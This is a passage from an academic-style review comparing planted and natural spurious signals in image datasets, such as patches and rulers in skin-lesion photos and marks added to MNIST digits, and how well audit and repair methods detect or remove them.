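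Natural signals often correlate with other properties of the image, while planted marks do not. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that skin images with patches also show the lesion at a different scale, which may make them easier to classify even without the patch. If the patches come from a study of children, the patients' age differs as well. Erasing the patch leaves these differences in place.

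Several natural signals can occur in the same dataset. *Interpretations are useful* describes a network trained to ignore the coloured patches. The network's heatmaps showed that it did, but it had still learned that rulers are more common beside malignant lesions. An auditor who stopped after finding the patches would have missed the rulers. Most experiments with planted signals add only one signal and end when the method finds it.

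### Whether planted signals are too easy

These differences support the objection that planted tests are too easy. Rahman and colleagues raise a version of this objection about clinical features, but it also applies to natural artifacts. A method may find a sharp mark that appears on every image of one class and on no others, yet miss rulers that are only somewhat more common in images of melanomas.

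Linhardt and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison, though of repairs instead of audits. Besides the natural signals, they planted a three-pixel mark in the corner of 70 percent of the handwritten eights in MNIST. Adding the mark to every test digit cost the network about 30 percent of its accuracy. They then tried to repair each network with up to 700 clean images per class and no example of the signal. Their best method finds the principal components of a layer's activations and multiplies each component *h* by

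*c* = E[*h*²] / (E[*h*²] + *λ*),

where E is the average over the clean images and *λ* sets the strength of the repair. Components that clean images hardly activate shrink towards zero, and the hope is that the signal is among them.

The repair almost eliminated the effect of the planted mark. On skin photographs with coloured patches, it raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points but did not remove the effect, and every other method did worse. Retraining on clean skin photographs barely changed accuracy on patched ones. For mountain bikes, no repair improved accuracy on images with the grey frame.

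The planted case was clearly the easiest, but the simplicity of its images and network may matter more than the origin of the signal. MNIST digits are much simpler than skin photographs, and Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the small network had represented the mark almost separately from everything else. In the ISIC timestamp experiment described earlier, the signal was also planted, but the repair had little effect in two of three networks.

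Tests with planted signals can also be harder than natural cases. Heatmaps revealed the dark row because the leopard test images had it, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' test for unknown signals used images without the signal. Activation clustering needs unmarked images in the marked class, and *Data AUDIT* cannot detect a signal that occurs on every image of one class and nowhere else. Both methods would have marked and unmarked images of the same class to compare if 15 percent of hummingbirds had a feeder or 48 percent of benign lesions had a patch.

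This limits the usual reply to the objection, which is that a method should not be trusted on a hard natural signal if it fails on an easy planted one. The reply is sound when the planted signal is easier for that particular method. For example, it works well against heatmaps that highlight a watermark equally whether or not the network uses it, because a less conspicuous signal mixed with real features would hardly make them more accurate. But if a method fails only because the dose is 100 percent or the test images are clean, the reply does not work, because the failure identifies a condition that the method needs and that many natural datasets meet.

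Experimenters could make the comparison fairer by copying the natural conditions. They could plant a ruler on 13 percent of malignant and 5 percent of benign images, leave it in the test set at the same rates, and keep the artifacts already there. Rane and colleagues' skin experiment comes closest because it varied the dose of the planted lens and audited it alongside seven natural artifacts. But their lens appeared only on melanomas, which made it a more reliable clue than the rulers.
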